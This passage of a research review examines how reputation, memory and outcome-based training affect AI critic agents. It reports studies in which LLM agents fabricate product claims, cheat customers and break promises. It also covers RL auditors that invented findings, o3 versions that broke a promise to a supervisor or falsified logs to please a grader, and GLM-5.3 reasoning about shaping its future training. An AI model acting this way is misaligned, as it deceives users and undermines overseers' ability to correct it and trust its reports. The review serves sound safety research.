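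The penalty was still useful because it determined which merchants received the warning and when. An operator could similarly add a note to a critic's memory whenever a past judgement turned out badly. A merchant's rating falls one round after it makes a change, so "reverse your last change" usually identifies the right one. But the migration critic may have reviewed a dozen other plans before a result arrives, so its note would have to name the objection it refers to.

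Chance is a bigger problem, because when a critic honestly warns of a 30% risk of data loss, the loss usually doesn't happen. If the operator treated each of those warnings as a mistake and wrote a note against repeating it, the critic would soon learn to stop reporting 30% risks. The operator would need to base its notes on scores over many forecasts, just as the marketplace ignores a few stray complaints.

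Yang and colleagues also told some merchants about the forgiven complaint rate and advised them to stay just below it. The merchants could not judge where the limit was, so they fabricated 47–77% of their added claims and their reputations collapsed. A merchant that calculated perfectly would have done better, so part of the rule's success came from the models' poor arithmetic.

### Experts whose customers can recognise them

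Customers eventually complain about a merchant's false claims, but they may never discover that an expert recommended more work than the job needed. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies this kind of market, which resembles the car mechanic's in the theory of bad reputation. In each market, four GPT-5.1 experts compete for four GPT-5.1 customers over 16 rounds. Each customer has a small or a large problem with equal probability, and only the experts know which. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. The customer gets a value of 10 if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't, and pays either way.

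An expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a large problem (under-treatment), by giving the expensive one for a small problem (over-treatment), or by charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one (overcharging). In every condition, agents keep a history of their own prices, choices and payoffs. Experts' labels change every round unless the condition includes reputation, in which case they stay fixed so that a customer can avoid an expert that treated it badly. Customers never see how an expert treated other customers.

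The effects depended heavily on what the prompt told experts to care about. Experts told to maximise their own payoff planned to under-treat almost every customer with a large problem, whether or not customers could recognise individual experts. Customers did worse when they could recognise them, earning a total of $55 over the 16 rounds instead of $160. They would have earned about $102 by staying out of the market.

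Experts with no stated objective responded a little when customers could recognise them. In completed trades, under-treatment fell from 99.8% to 86.7% of cases. The experts planned to overcharge about two percentage points less often, but overcharging in completed trades rose from 62% to 100%. Customers still earned more in total, $184 instead of $103.

When customers could recognise them, experts told to care only about fairness planned to over-treat about 22 percentage points more often, and those told to maximise the joint payoff about 11 points more often. The second group also became less likely to under-treat or overcharge. Erlei and Meub attribute the first group's over-treatment to an attempt to even out payoffs, since a customer gains more from a successful cheap treatment than from an expensive one.

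The closest equivalent for a critic is a needless objection. A missed fault, like under-treatment, causes a visible failure, but a team that repairs a script with no faults sees only that the migration went well. A critic trying both to help and to keep a good record may therefore recommend too many repairs, unless someone checks whether they were necessary. This parallel is suggestive at best, because the increase appeared only in experts with particular instructions.

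Reputation had the opposite effect in another version of the market, where customers could verify which treatment they had received. There, the fair-minded experts over-treated more when customers could not recognise them. This is closer to Ely and Välimäki's mechanic, who avoids expensive repairs because customers who see them grow suspicious.

Reputation had little effect on selfish experts, largely because customers did not act on it. They entered the market once prices were low enough and kept returning to experts that had cheated them. In theory, the experts also had no reason to behave better, since everyone knew the game would end after 16 rounds. In a comparable experiment with people, reputation reduced under-treatment from 73% to 64% and overcharging from 79% to 62%. A company would make the same mistake as the GPT-5.1 customers if it chose critics for their speed or low cost regardless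 of their records.

### Meeting again or meeting a stranger

In the expert market, an expert's bad record could drive away only the customer it had cheated. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared that kind of lasting relationship with a reputation that strangers can see. It used four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0.

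In the repetition condition, the same players meet every round and see what happened in their last three rounds. In the reputation condition, each player gets a new partner every round and sees what happened in that partner's last three rounds. After each round, there is an 80% chance of another. By the same reasoning as in the honesty condition, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is worthwhile if that chance is at least 50% and later partners punish defection, so the experiment gives selfish players ample reason to cooperate.

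The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and two configurations of Gemini 3 Flash, each told to maximise its own points. Tewolde and colleagues scaled the results so that 0 means everyone defected and 1 means everyone cooperated. The average was 0.07 with no mechanism, 0.59 with repetition and 0.32 with reputation. When players could also see the records of their partners' earlier partners, the average fell to 0.23, although theory suggests this information should help players tell justified punishment from selfishness.

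The models also used the records in odd ways. They were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. In extra prisoner's dilemma tests with reputation, they cooperated more when another round was less likely, the reverse of what the honesty condition predicts. The models often justified their decisions as serving their own interests, but these results suggest they were not correctly weighing the future benefits of a good reputation.

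These results support the suggestion that companies should rotate critics to prevent collusion. Models cooperated much more with a familiar partner than with a series of strangers, even when they could see the strangers' records. A fixed pairing of proposer and critic is therefore more likely to produce a tacit bargain than a rotating one. But the results also imply that a visible record is a fairly weak way to make a critic behave well towards people it hasn't worked with before.

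Two other mechanisms did better than repetition. Letting players delegate their moves to a mediator with a published policy produced an average of 0.70, and letting them agree on payments that depended on what each player did produced 0.80. The payments changed what an action earned immediately, so the players had less need to think about later rounds.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. The average rose from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition. No model learned during the simulation, so cooperation increased only because the mix of models changed.

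### Telling a model that others will see

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested how an audience affects models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma. Half of the prompts stated that the choice would be public, that future opponents would see it, and that it would change the player's reputation score. The other half stated that the choice was anonymous and unrecorded. Each trial lasted one round, so the future opponents never appeared.

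The models were small open ones with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Making a model's choices public, which put its own reputation at stake, raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in models trained to reason at length before answering and by 3.9 points in ordinary instruction-following models. The partner's reputation had a much larger effect. Reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones, and the other models did so 37 points more often.

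Telling a critic that someone will later score its objection may therefore have only a small effect. The effect may also be unreliable, because the instruction-following models responded inconsistently and at some reputation levels cooperated more in private than in public.

A different sentence had a larger effect in another of the study's tests, which lasted 30 rounds. In it, Jung and colleagues reminded models that the best immediate payoff may not lead to the highest total. Without the reminder, Qwen3 8B cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous opponents than with exploitative ones. With it, the difference rose to 80 points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no such improvement. Qwen3 could evidently plan further ahead but did not always do so without a prompt.

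### Promises and trust scores

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when agents can compare one another's words with their actions. Five agents play ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent plans privately, publicly announces what it will do, and then acts. Afterwards, each agent gives every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short explanation, and it rereads these assessments before planning the next round. Agents can't see the scores they receive, but they can see how others react.

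In groups where every agent ran the same model, the rate of broken promises varied widely between games. GPT-5.2 agents broke their promises 96.7% of the time in the diner's dilemma, in which players split a restaurant bill and are tempted to order an expensive meal, but only 15.3% of the time in a game that rewards coordinated effort. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 61.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the conditions with the most broken promises, the agents' private plans already included the deception in more than 90% of cases.

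In the diner's dilemma, groups of Claude agents broke all their promises in the first round, 6% in the second, and 12–28% after that, while groups of GPT agents broke 90–100% in all ten rounds. In the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone loses unless at least one player makes a sacrifice, the share of promises that GPT agents broke rose from 10% to more than 30% over the ten rounds. Every group used trust scores, so these results can't show whether the scores caused any of the changes.

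GPT-5.2 behaved differently when it played the diner's dilemma with Claude Opus 4.6. At first, both models promised to order the cheap meal about 90% of the time and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both said they would order the expensive meal and did. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4, although their choices and low payoffs stayed the same.

This result is mildly encouraging for AI critics, because operators mainly want truthful statements from them. But a player loses little by making an announcement once everyone expects the expensive order, whereas a critic may lose the team's goodwill by raising an objection that delays a release.

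A trusting model can also earn much less than the models it plays with. One Llama agent playing with four GPT agents earned an average of 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37 each. The Llama agent adjusted its choices to the others' promises, but the GPT agents ignored them. The gap lasted all ten rounds, despite the trust scores.

### Using another agent's record

Accurate records are of limited use if nobody acts on them properly. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with five agents who negotiate 20 projects in succession. A deal needs four of the five to accept it, and one agent secretly wants every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the others assign trust scores between 0 and 1, and only these scores carry over to the next.

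The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth negotiation, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments in the main setting. Yet showing the agents these scores did not significantly increase the number of deals. Agents often rejected an acceptable offer from an honest party in the hope of a better one. They did not realise that their own vote was decisive because the saboteur was certain to reject the offer.

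Guidance on how to use the scores raised Grok's agreement rate by 9 to 23 percentage points compared with having no scores, with the largest gain from 45.5% to 68.5%. The guidance brought no significant improvement when every score was 0.5 or when the scores were random, so accurate scores mattered too. The researchers also gave guided agents the scores that unguided agents had formed earlier. In the setting with only one hard bargainer, this raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points over the unguided agents, so most of the benefit came from using existing information better. Gemini identified the saboteur more reliably than Grok but gained less, because it often ignored its trust scores when voting.

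The saboteur's prompt fixed its goal, so the experiment could not show whether a low score would make it behave better. The experiment is more informative about the people or agents who read a critic's record. A team that sees a critic's past scores may need explicit instructions for using them, such as "repair any plan that a highly rated critic gives a risk above 20%."

How the scores are formed matters even more for critics. In one method, agents rated one another with a rubric that counted, among other things, how often a party rejected proposals that most others accepted. With this rubric, Gemini gave low trust scores mainly to honest parties that bargained hard. When the agents chose their own criteria, they gave 73–77% of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise. A critic's job is to object when others are satisfied, so ratings like these from fellow agents could punish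 it for doing that job well. Scores based on how the plan later turned out avoid this problem.

### Where the experiments agree and clash

The six main studies used different kinds of record, lasted for different lengths of time and tested models from several generations.

| Study | What carries over | Length | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The merchant's rating and sales, sometimes with a warning | 6 rounds | Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
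| Erlei and Meub | Each agent's own history, with or without recognisable experts | 16 rounds | GPT-5.1 |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Up to three past rounds of play | About 5 rounds on average | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B |
| Jung and colleagues, audience test | Nothing, though the prompt describes past scores and future opponents | 1 round | Qwen3 8B, DeepSeek-R1 7B, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B |
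| Shi and colleagues | Trust scores for the other players | 10 rounds | GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Sarker and colleagues | Trust scores for the other parties | 20 negotiations | Mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast |

In several of these experiments, a record had little effect when models had to work out its implications for themselves. Merchants did not connect falling ratings with their false claims, customers returned to experts that had cheated them, and negotiators failed to use accurate trust scores. It often helped to give the models specific advice when they were making a decision.

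The merchants that read the reputation rule in every round are an exception, since their fabrication rate stayed near 50%. They had also read that they would lose buyers if they left out an attractive feature that a rival advertised, which conflicted with the reputation rule. The negotiators faced no such conflict, because their guidance helped them reach the deals they were already seeking. Critics are more like the merchants, because a critic told both to protect its record and to keep the release on schedule may well follow the second instruction.

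Results differ on how much history helps. Keeping the warning in memory stabilised the merchants' honesty, but in *CoopEval* the models cooperated less when they saw longer or more detailed records, possibly because the merchants' memory held a single lesson with a clear instruction, whereas the game players had to interpret a list of past moves. If so, a critic would benefit more from a few short lessons than from its full list of resolved objections, which the operator could keep for its own use.

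Their results also differ on how models treat a partner with a good record. The small models in *SODE* cooperated more with highly rated partners, while those in *CoopEval* trusted a newcomer more than a partner that had just cooperated. *SODE* summarised the partner's past as a number and *CoopEval* listed the moves. The two papers also used different models, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

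None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, and behaviour can change considerably between generations. Without a mechanism to encourage cooperation, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the *CoopEval* games, while the newer models almost always defected. An operator that replaces its critic's model would therefore need to retest whether the critic responds to its record.

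## Training on scored outcomes as an alternative to a career

In those experiments, the model received the record as text in its prompt. A developer can instead score a critic's forecasts once the outcomes are known and use the scores to adjust its weights. The developer can then deploy a critic that has the habits that earned good scores in training but doesn't remember earlier reviews or expect a reward for the next one.

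### How a score reaches the weights

Turtel and colleagues trained forecasters in this way. The model answers each question eight times, each time giving its reasoning and then a probability. Because the events have already happened, software can score all eight answers at once. It subtracts their average score from each score, and the training algorithm then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. The next question starts with a fresh context.

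Suppose a developer has an archive of many plans like the database migration, 30% of which lost data, and the model gives four forecasts for each plan. The table shows how far each forecast's score is above or below the group average.

| Forecast | Brier rule, data lost | Brier rule, no data lost | Brier rule, average over the archive | Logarithmic rule, average over the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
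| 0.1 | −0.285 | +0.115 | −0.005 | −0.062 |
| 0.2 | −0.115 | +0.085 | +0.025 | +0.063 |
| 0.3 | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.035 | +0.091 |
| 0.6 | +0.365 | −0.235 | −0.055 | −0.092 |

Training favours the forecast of 0.6 on a single plan that lost data, but over the whole archive it favours the honest forecast, 0.3, under either rule. The model needs no information about the scoring, because the algorithm changes the weights only after the answers are finished.

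An incentive, by contrast, depends on what the critic expects. A critic with a reputation to protect stays honest only if it gives enough weight to later tasks, so a retirement date or a 90-day wait for results can be enough to make it dishonest. A critic trained to be honest would forecast as honestly on its last day as on its first, and slow results would delay the training without weakening its effect. The drawback is that trained habits don't adapt. If the company began running a new kind of migration, a critic that cared about its record might read more carefully, but a trained critic wouldn't change until the developer retrained it.

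Training strengthens whatever raises the reward, so a bonus for heeded warnings would encourage exaggeration here too.

A live warning can prevent the loss that would have proved it right. This can't happen when a critic trains on an archive of past plans, because nobody acts on its forecasts. But the archive records only what happened to each plan as the team ran it. If an engineer noticed a fault and repaired it first, the recorded outcome is that of the repaired plan. Teams usually repair obvious faults before running a plan, so the critic would get little practice with them.

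The method also needs many outcomes. Turtel and colleagues used 7,076 training questions. A company running one migration a week would need 136 years to collect that many. A developer would have to pool records from many companies, or train on other kinds of forecast and hope the skill carries over.

### Five scoring rules, five forecasters

A model that maximises its expected score should report its true belief under any strictly proper scoring rule. Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule still matters in training. They wrote 8,041 questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, in fields from geopolitics to sport, with 7 to 90 days between forecast and outcome, and kept 965 for testing. The training runs differed only in the scoring rule. All of them started from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and used the same questions, settings and number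 of steps.

Three of the five rules were the Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules. The spherical rule divides the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²), where r is the forecast. The other two came from a family that lets the designer choose which part of the probability scale matters most. Beta(2,8) emphasises errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises errors near one half.

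| Training rule | Log score (higher is better) | Brier loss | Calibration error | Ranking | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
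| No extra training | −0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The ranking figure is how often an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't.

Training with each of the five rules improved the original model. A forecaster that gave every test question the overall rate of 28.5% would have a Brier loss of about 0.204. The original model beat that by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model by 0.039, so training roughly doubled the advantage. The differences between most of the rules were much smaller. Longer reasoning didn't guarantee better forecasts, since the model trained with Beta(8,8) wrote the longest reasoning and improved the least.

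The same report scores best under both rules, but the rules differ in how much worse they score the others. This matters because training compares a handful of imperfect answers and stops after 200 steps. In the migration example, 0.3 is the best forecast under both rules. However, the Brier rule hardly discourages a forecast of 0.1, while the logarithmic rule discourages it about two thirds as strongly as a forecast of 0.6. A model could therefore learn different habits from the same archive, depending on the rule.

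Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split the improvements into less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), more information about the outcome, and less random noise. The Brier-trained model gained most from information, and the log-trained model had the least noise. They suggest that low noise suits a team that acts directly on single forecasts, while information is more useful for deciding which cases to review first. A company might therefore want a log-trained critic to assess one risky migration and a Brier-trained critic to choose which of 500 software changes an engineer should inspect.

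Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs with three random seeds. The difference between information and noise persisted across seeds, but the small differences in overall score depended on the seed. The other rules had one run each, so chance may explain some of their results. Turtel and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, combining models trained with different rules, since their errors may differ. That could help a company whose critics all miss the same faults.

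### Training confidence and fault-finding

A critic should also know how far to trust its own findings. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trained models to state the chance that an answer they had just given was correct. The model ends its answer with a whole number from 0 to 100. Before it writes that number, it assigns each possible number i a probability qᵢ, and the training loss is

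Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. This is the Brier loss averaged over every confidence the model might have stated, so training doesn't have to sample several answers. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

Training three small models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, reduced their average calibration error across that set and four others. The error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral 8B, and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5 7B. The gains were uneven; for example, the Qwen model's error on grade-school mathematics stayed at 0.13. Training with numbers also improved how well the models' "high", "medium" and "low" ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, so the models learned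 something more general than how to write percentages.

These questions had known answers, so nobody had to wait for an outcome. A developer could use the same method for objections that a test can settle, such as a claim that the conversion script drops records with no postcode. But the method teaches a model how confident to be about a claim it has already made, not which claims are worth making.

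In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other AI models and report any troubling behaviour. The researchers had used the target models' instructions to plant hidden behaviours, so they knew what there was to find.

They first rewarded each investigation separately, either for how concerning its findings looked or for success against a target with a planted behaviour. Both rewards failed because the auditors learned to invent alarming findings or report conclusions they had never established. This should worry anyone who plans to reward a critic for objections, because a critic can learn to invent faults even when it has no memory or reputation to promote.

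Training worked better when the reward came from a judge comparing two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. Half of the training targets had no planted behaviour, and Rosu and Wang found that these were necessary to keep false alarms low. With this training, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reached an audit quality of 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The trained Haiku scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms. It also did well on harder targets whose hidden behaviours came from training instead of instructions.

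A developer could train the migration critic in a similar way, by planting faults in half of a set of sound plans. This would produce thousands of outcomes without a 90-day wait. The main risk is that the critic becomes good at finding only the kinds of fault that developers think to plant.

### A predictor with no interest in the outcome

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that an AI predictor should have no interest in what happens as a result of its predictions, whereas the rest of the debate over critics' stakes concerns how to give critics the right interests. In their proposed design, Scientist AI, training moves a model towards the probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from its starting assumptions and a fixed set of data. The system converts ordinary text into records that someone made a claim, so the model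 can learn that people say certain things without learning to say them itself. The paper sets out what this conversion must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

The central requirement is consequence invariance. Training may correct the predictor for giving the wrong probability of a future event, but it may never favour one version of the predictor over another because deploying it would lead to better results. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, such as how the risk will change once people read its warning, if the migration team asks.

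Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance formally. They consider every way of rearranging possible futures that leaves the past and the initial probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its rearranged counterpart the same way. In their example, a number moves one step left or right at random, and the published forecast influences the direction. The setup is symmetric around zero, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat a move right from 5 exactly as it treats a move left from −5. A predictor that always pulled the number towards 5 would fail the test, because its mirror image would pull towards −5. But a predictor that always pulled the number towards zero would pass, so the test misses some kinds of steering.

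The requirement rules out much of what a career would involve. Turtel and colleagues' training seems compatible with the informal version, because the scores came from past events that no forecast could influence. A company that retrained its critic on the results of its own live warnings would violate the requirement, since the critic could then score well by making events easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues also forbid choosing between versions of a predictor by their errors after deployment. A company does much the same when it keeps the critic with the better record on day 90 and retires the other. Bengio and colleagues do allow developers to add later observations to the data for a new training run, as ordinary records of what happened.

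### What the theorem bounds

In the design, a guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor expects to raise the probability of a specified harm by too much. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm above a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their theorem states that, at any point in training,

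probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group all possible predictors by training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the ideal probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any group. If no group begins with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

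The proof takes a few lines because the theorem assumes that C exists. The difficult part is showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because a serious harm would need many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot causes such harm only if its guardrail wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence. I find the example too reassuring, because a single learned bias can make a neural network repeat the same error thousands of times.

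They argue that C should be small because consequence-invariant training does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could favour them only through an accidental link between danger and something it does reward, such as coherence. Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

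The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, misuse by people, or the safety of agents that developers build around the predictor. It also measures danger by the ideal probabilities given the data, which may be too low for a real hazard. If the data contained no sign that the conversion script could fail, even a perfectly honest predictor would approve the migration.

### What a critic without motives would lack

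As a critic, a disinterested predictor would have no reason to soften the 30% forecast to please the team, exaggerate it to win attention, or let the migration fail in order to be proved right. It would also gain nothing from a bargain with the proposer.

But it would answer only the questions it received. If someone asks about the risk of data loss, it might honestly answer 10%, the usual rate for migrations, and miss the fault in the script. A component called the Explainer suggests facts that might bear on a question, and training improves those suggestions. The system therefore does some searching, but only around a question that someone has already asked.

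Bengio and colleagues leave any further initiative to ordinary, inspectable software around the predictor. For a critic, that software might generate a hundred ways in which the plan could fail, use the predictor to estimate the probability of each, and report the largest risks. The predictor would need no motive to make these estimates. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a useful possibility and when to stop searching. If a developer trained a second model to search for faults, the problem that Rosu and Wang found could return, although the predictor could reject many of the invented faults.

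A predictor also wouldn't go to a manager if the team dismissed its forecast after a quick glance. It would only give the same number again when asked. The company would need a rule for escalating risky plans, such as requiring two people to sign off on any plan with a forecast risk above 20%.

### Whether training leaves a model caring about its score

Training may give the critic an interest in its score, not only the good habits assumed so far. A model that repeatedly earns rewards might learn to work out what the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards and then provide it. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect while the grader rewards what the developers want, because a reward-seeker then behaves like a model with the intended aims.

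Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test whether a model seeks reward by changing what it believes about its grader. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learns the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will behave differently, and the size of the difference measures its reward-seeking.

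The researchers used training instead of a prompt because models may disbelieve a strange claim in a prompt or take it as a sign of a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 read about a conflict between the grader and users, concluded that someone was testing it, and sided with the users.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one long capabilities training run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish a coding task. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a log, showed the same pattern.

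Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 kinds of coding task, the models followed the grader more as training went on. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others. The method also worked on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with rewards that they could earn by cheating. On one measure of style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for the version of GPT-OSS-120B trained this way, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points.

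The main evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run, mostly on short coding tasks, and may not generalise. In December 2026, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* reported a failed attempt to replicate the increase on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. Olmo's training may have been too limited to produce reward-seeking, or the method may need careful adjustment for each model, as Højmark and colleagues warn.

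Reward-seeking is only sometimes a problem for a critic. If the critic believes its score depends on whether data is lost, it will seek a good score by forecasting honestly, but it may approve the migration if it believes the grader prefers reassuring reviews. After deployment there may be no grader, and the critic would have to guess who is judging it. A developer therefore can't assume that a critic expects no reward just because nobody plans to give it one.

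The same tendency might make a critic with no memory more careful when someone tells it that it will be scored later. The o3 results make this plausible, but the models in that study learned their beliefs through training, so a sentence in a prompt might have less effect.

None of these results shows that a model cares about anything beyond the current episode. Højmark and colleagues distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as keeping its goals unchanged or gaining influence later. Their method can't tell the two apart. A model that cares only about the score for its current answer would behave the same way on both tests as one with plans for the next month.

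### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to show one way a general interest in reward could arise. Suppose training covers 50 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind is strengthened on one task in 50, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can help with all 50, so it may win even if it is rare at the start. In the model, more varied training can make up for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking. Each time that probability is halved, the variety must be multiplied by about the same factor for reward-seeking to still win.

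Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns such arguments into a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It too predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many settings, including reward-seeking. The researchers tested the framework on real training runs.

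This suggests that a critic trained only to forecast migration failures would be less likely to develop a general tendency to attend to graders than one trained on many tasks with many kinds of reward. But a developer would probably start from a general-purpose model already trained in that varied way. Forecast training might then add good habits to a model that already attended to graders. We can't tell from either work how far ahead a reward-seeking model would look.

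### Reasoning about the next update

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model can consider effects beyond one episode. It found that GLM-5.3, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasons about how its actions might change later models through training. For example, the model may consider that misbehaving now could make similar behaviour more likely in future, and let this influence its decision. The researchers weren't trying to produce such reasoning, and the tasks didn't mention training or future models.

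This is the first evidence in this report that a model without persistent memory can treat its own weights as a link to the future. A critic that reasoned this way would have a stake in a review even if it could never read its own record, but it might care about something quite different from its score. In the published examples, GLM-5.3 seemed concerned with what kind of agent later versions would be and appeared to believe it was protecting goals its developers wanted.

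The evidence is limited because the reasoning was occasional and written reasoning doesn't always determine what a model does. The examples also came from ordinary behavioural tests, in which the model believed it might be in training, so they don't show that it has ever changed the result of a real training run. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate thinking about graders during training.

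They are concerned because the same reasoning would help a model with bad goals to behave well in training, keep those goals, and act on them after deployment. It could also weaken the scoring loop for critics. Suppose a critic believes that future versions should always warn of high risk, and gives the migration a risk of 60% in all eight of its answers. Every answer then scores the group average, whether or not data is lost, so training on that plan does not correct the critic. The algorithm can favour an honest 30% only if the critic sometimes gives that answer.

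A developer could respond by adding forecasts from other models to the group, or by training the critic directly on recorded outcomes. Højmark and Newman recommend looking for this kind of reasoning throughout training, because a test of the finished model might come too late to show how it had influenced its own updates.

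## Deployed agents with memories and public records

Companies that can't retrain a rented model can still give its agents a record that lasts from one job to the next, either as notes that the agent reads or as a public score that other people read. Both were in use by late 2026. The best-documented examples show what happens to memories and scores outside an experiment, though the agents in them are not critics.

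### What a commercial agent remembers

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains how memory works in Managed Agents, the company's service for running agents on long jobs. An agent carries nothing from one session to the next unless a developer attaches a memory store, a collection of text documents that the agent sees as a folder. The documents might hold user preferences, project conventions, background knowledge and earlier mistakes, and the agent reads and edits them with its ordinary file tools.

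People can edit them too, for example to correct a bad memory or to fill a store before the agent first runs. A developer can also attach a store as read-only, and the system then rejects any change the agent tries to make. The migration critic could have one store for its own notes and a read-only one for its resolved forecasts, so that it could read its record but not change it.

The system saves every version of a document and records who changed it. It may delete these versions after 30 days, although it always keeps the recent versions of documents still in use. If a forecast takes 90 days to resolve and the critic rewrites its notes every day, its original 30% estimate may be deleted before anyone knows whether data was lost, unless the operator has exported it.

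Anthropic launched dreaming, its process for tidying these stores, on 6 May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and still offered it only as a research preview late in the year. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the process takes one store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged, outdated or contradicted entries replaced, and new insights added. It does not change the original store.

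This kind of tidying suits advice about file formats better than a track record. Suppose the memory contains a March entry in which the critic warned of data loss and a June entry recording that the migration went well. The process might drop the warning as outdated, but a scored record needs both entries. Developers can ask for some content to stay unchanged, though it would be safer to store the scores elsewhere.

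Memory stores contain only text and work with all of Anthropic's models, so they should survive a model upgrade. A note that the company's conversion scripts often corrupt rare records is as useful to the new model as it was to the old one. But a note that the critic tends to overestimate risks describes the old model, and could lead a well-calibrated replacement to underestimate them.

### Ratings that belong to a name

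A client hiring an unfamiliar agent on an open market can't see its private notes. *ERC-8004*, a draft Ethereum standard, describes public blockchain registries where owners list their agents and clients rate them. Each agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer to somebody else. The token points to a file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses where clients can reach it. The owner can change this file, which has no field for the underlying model.

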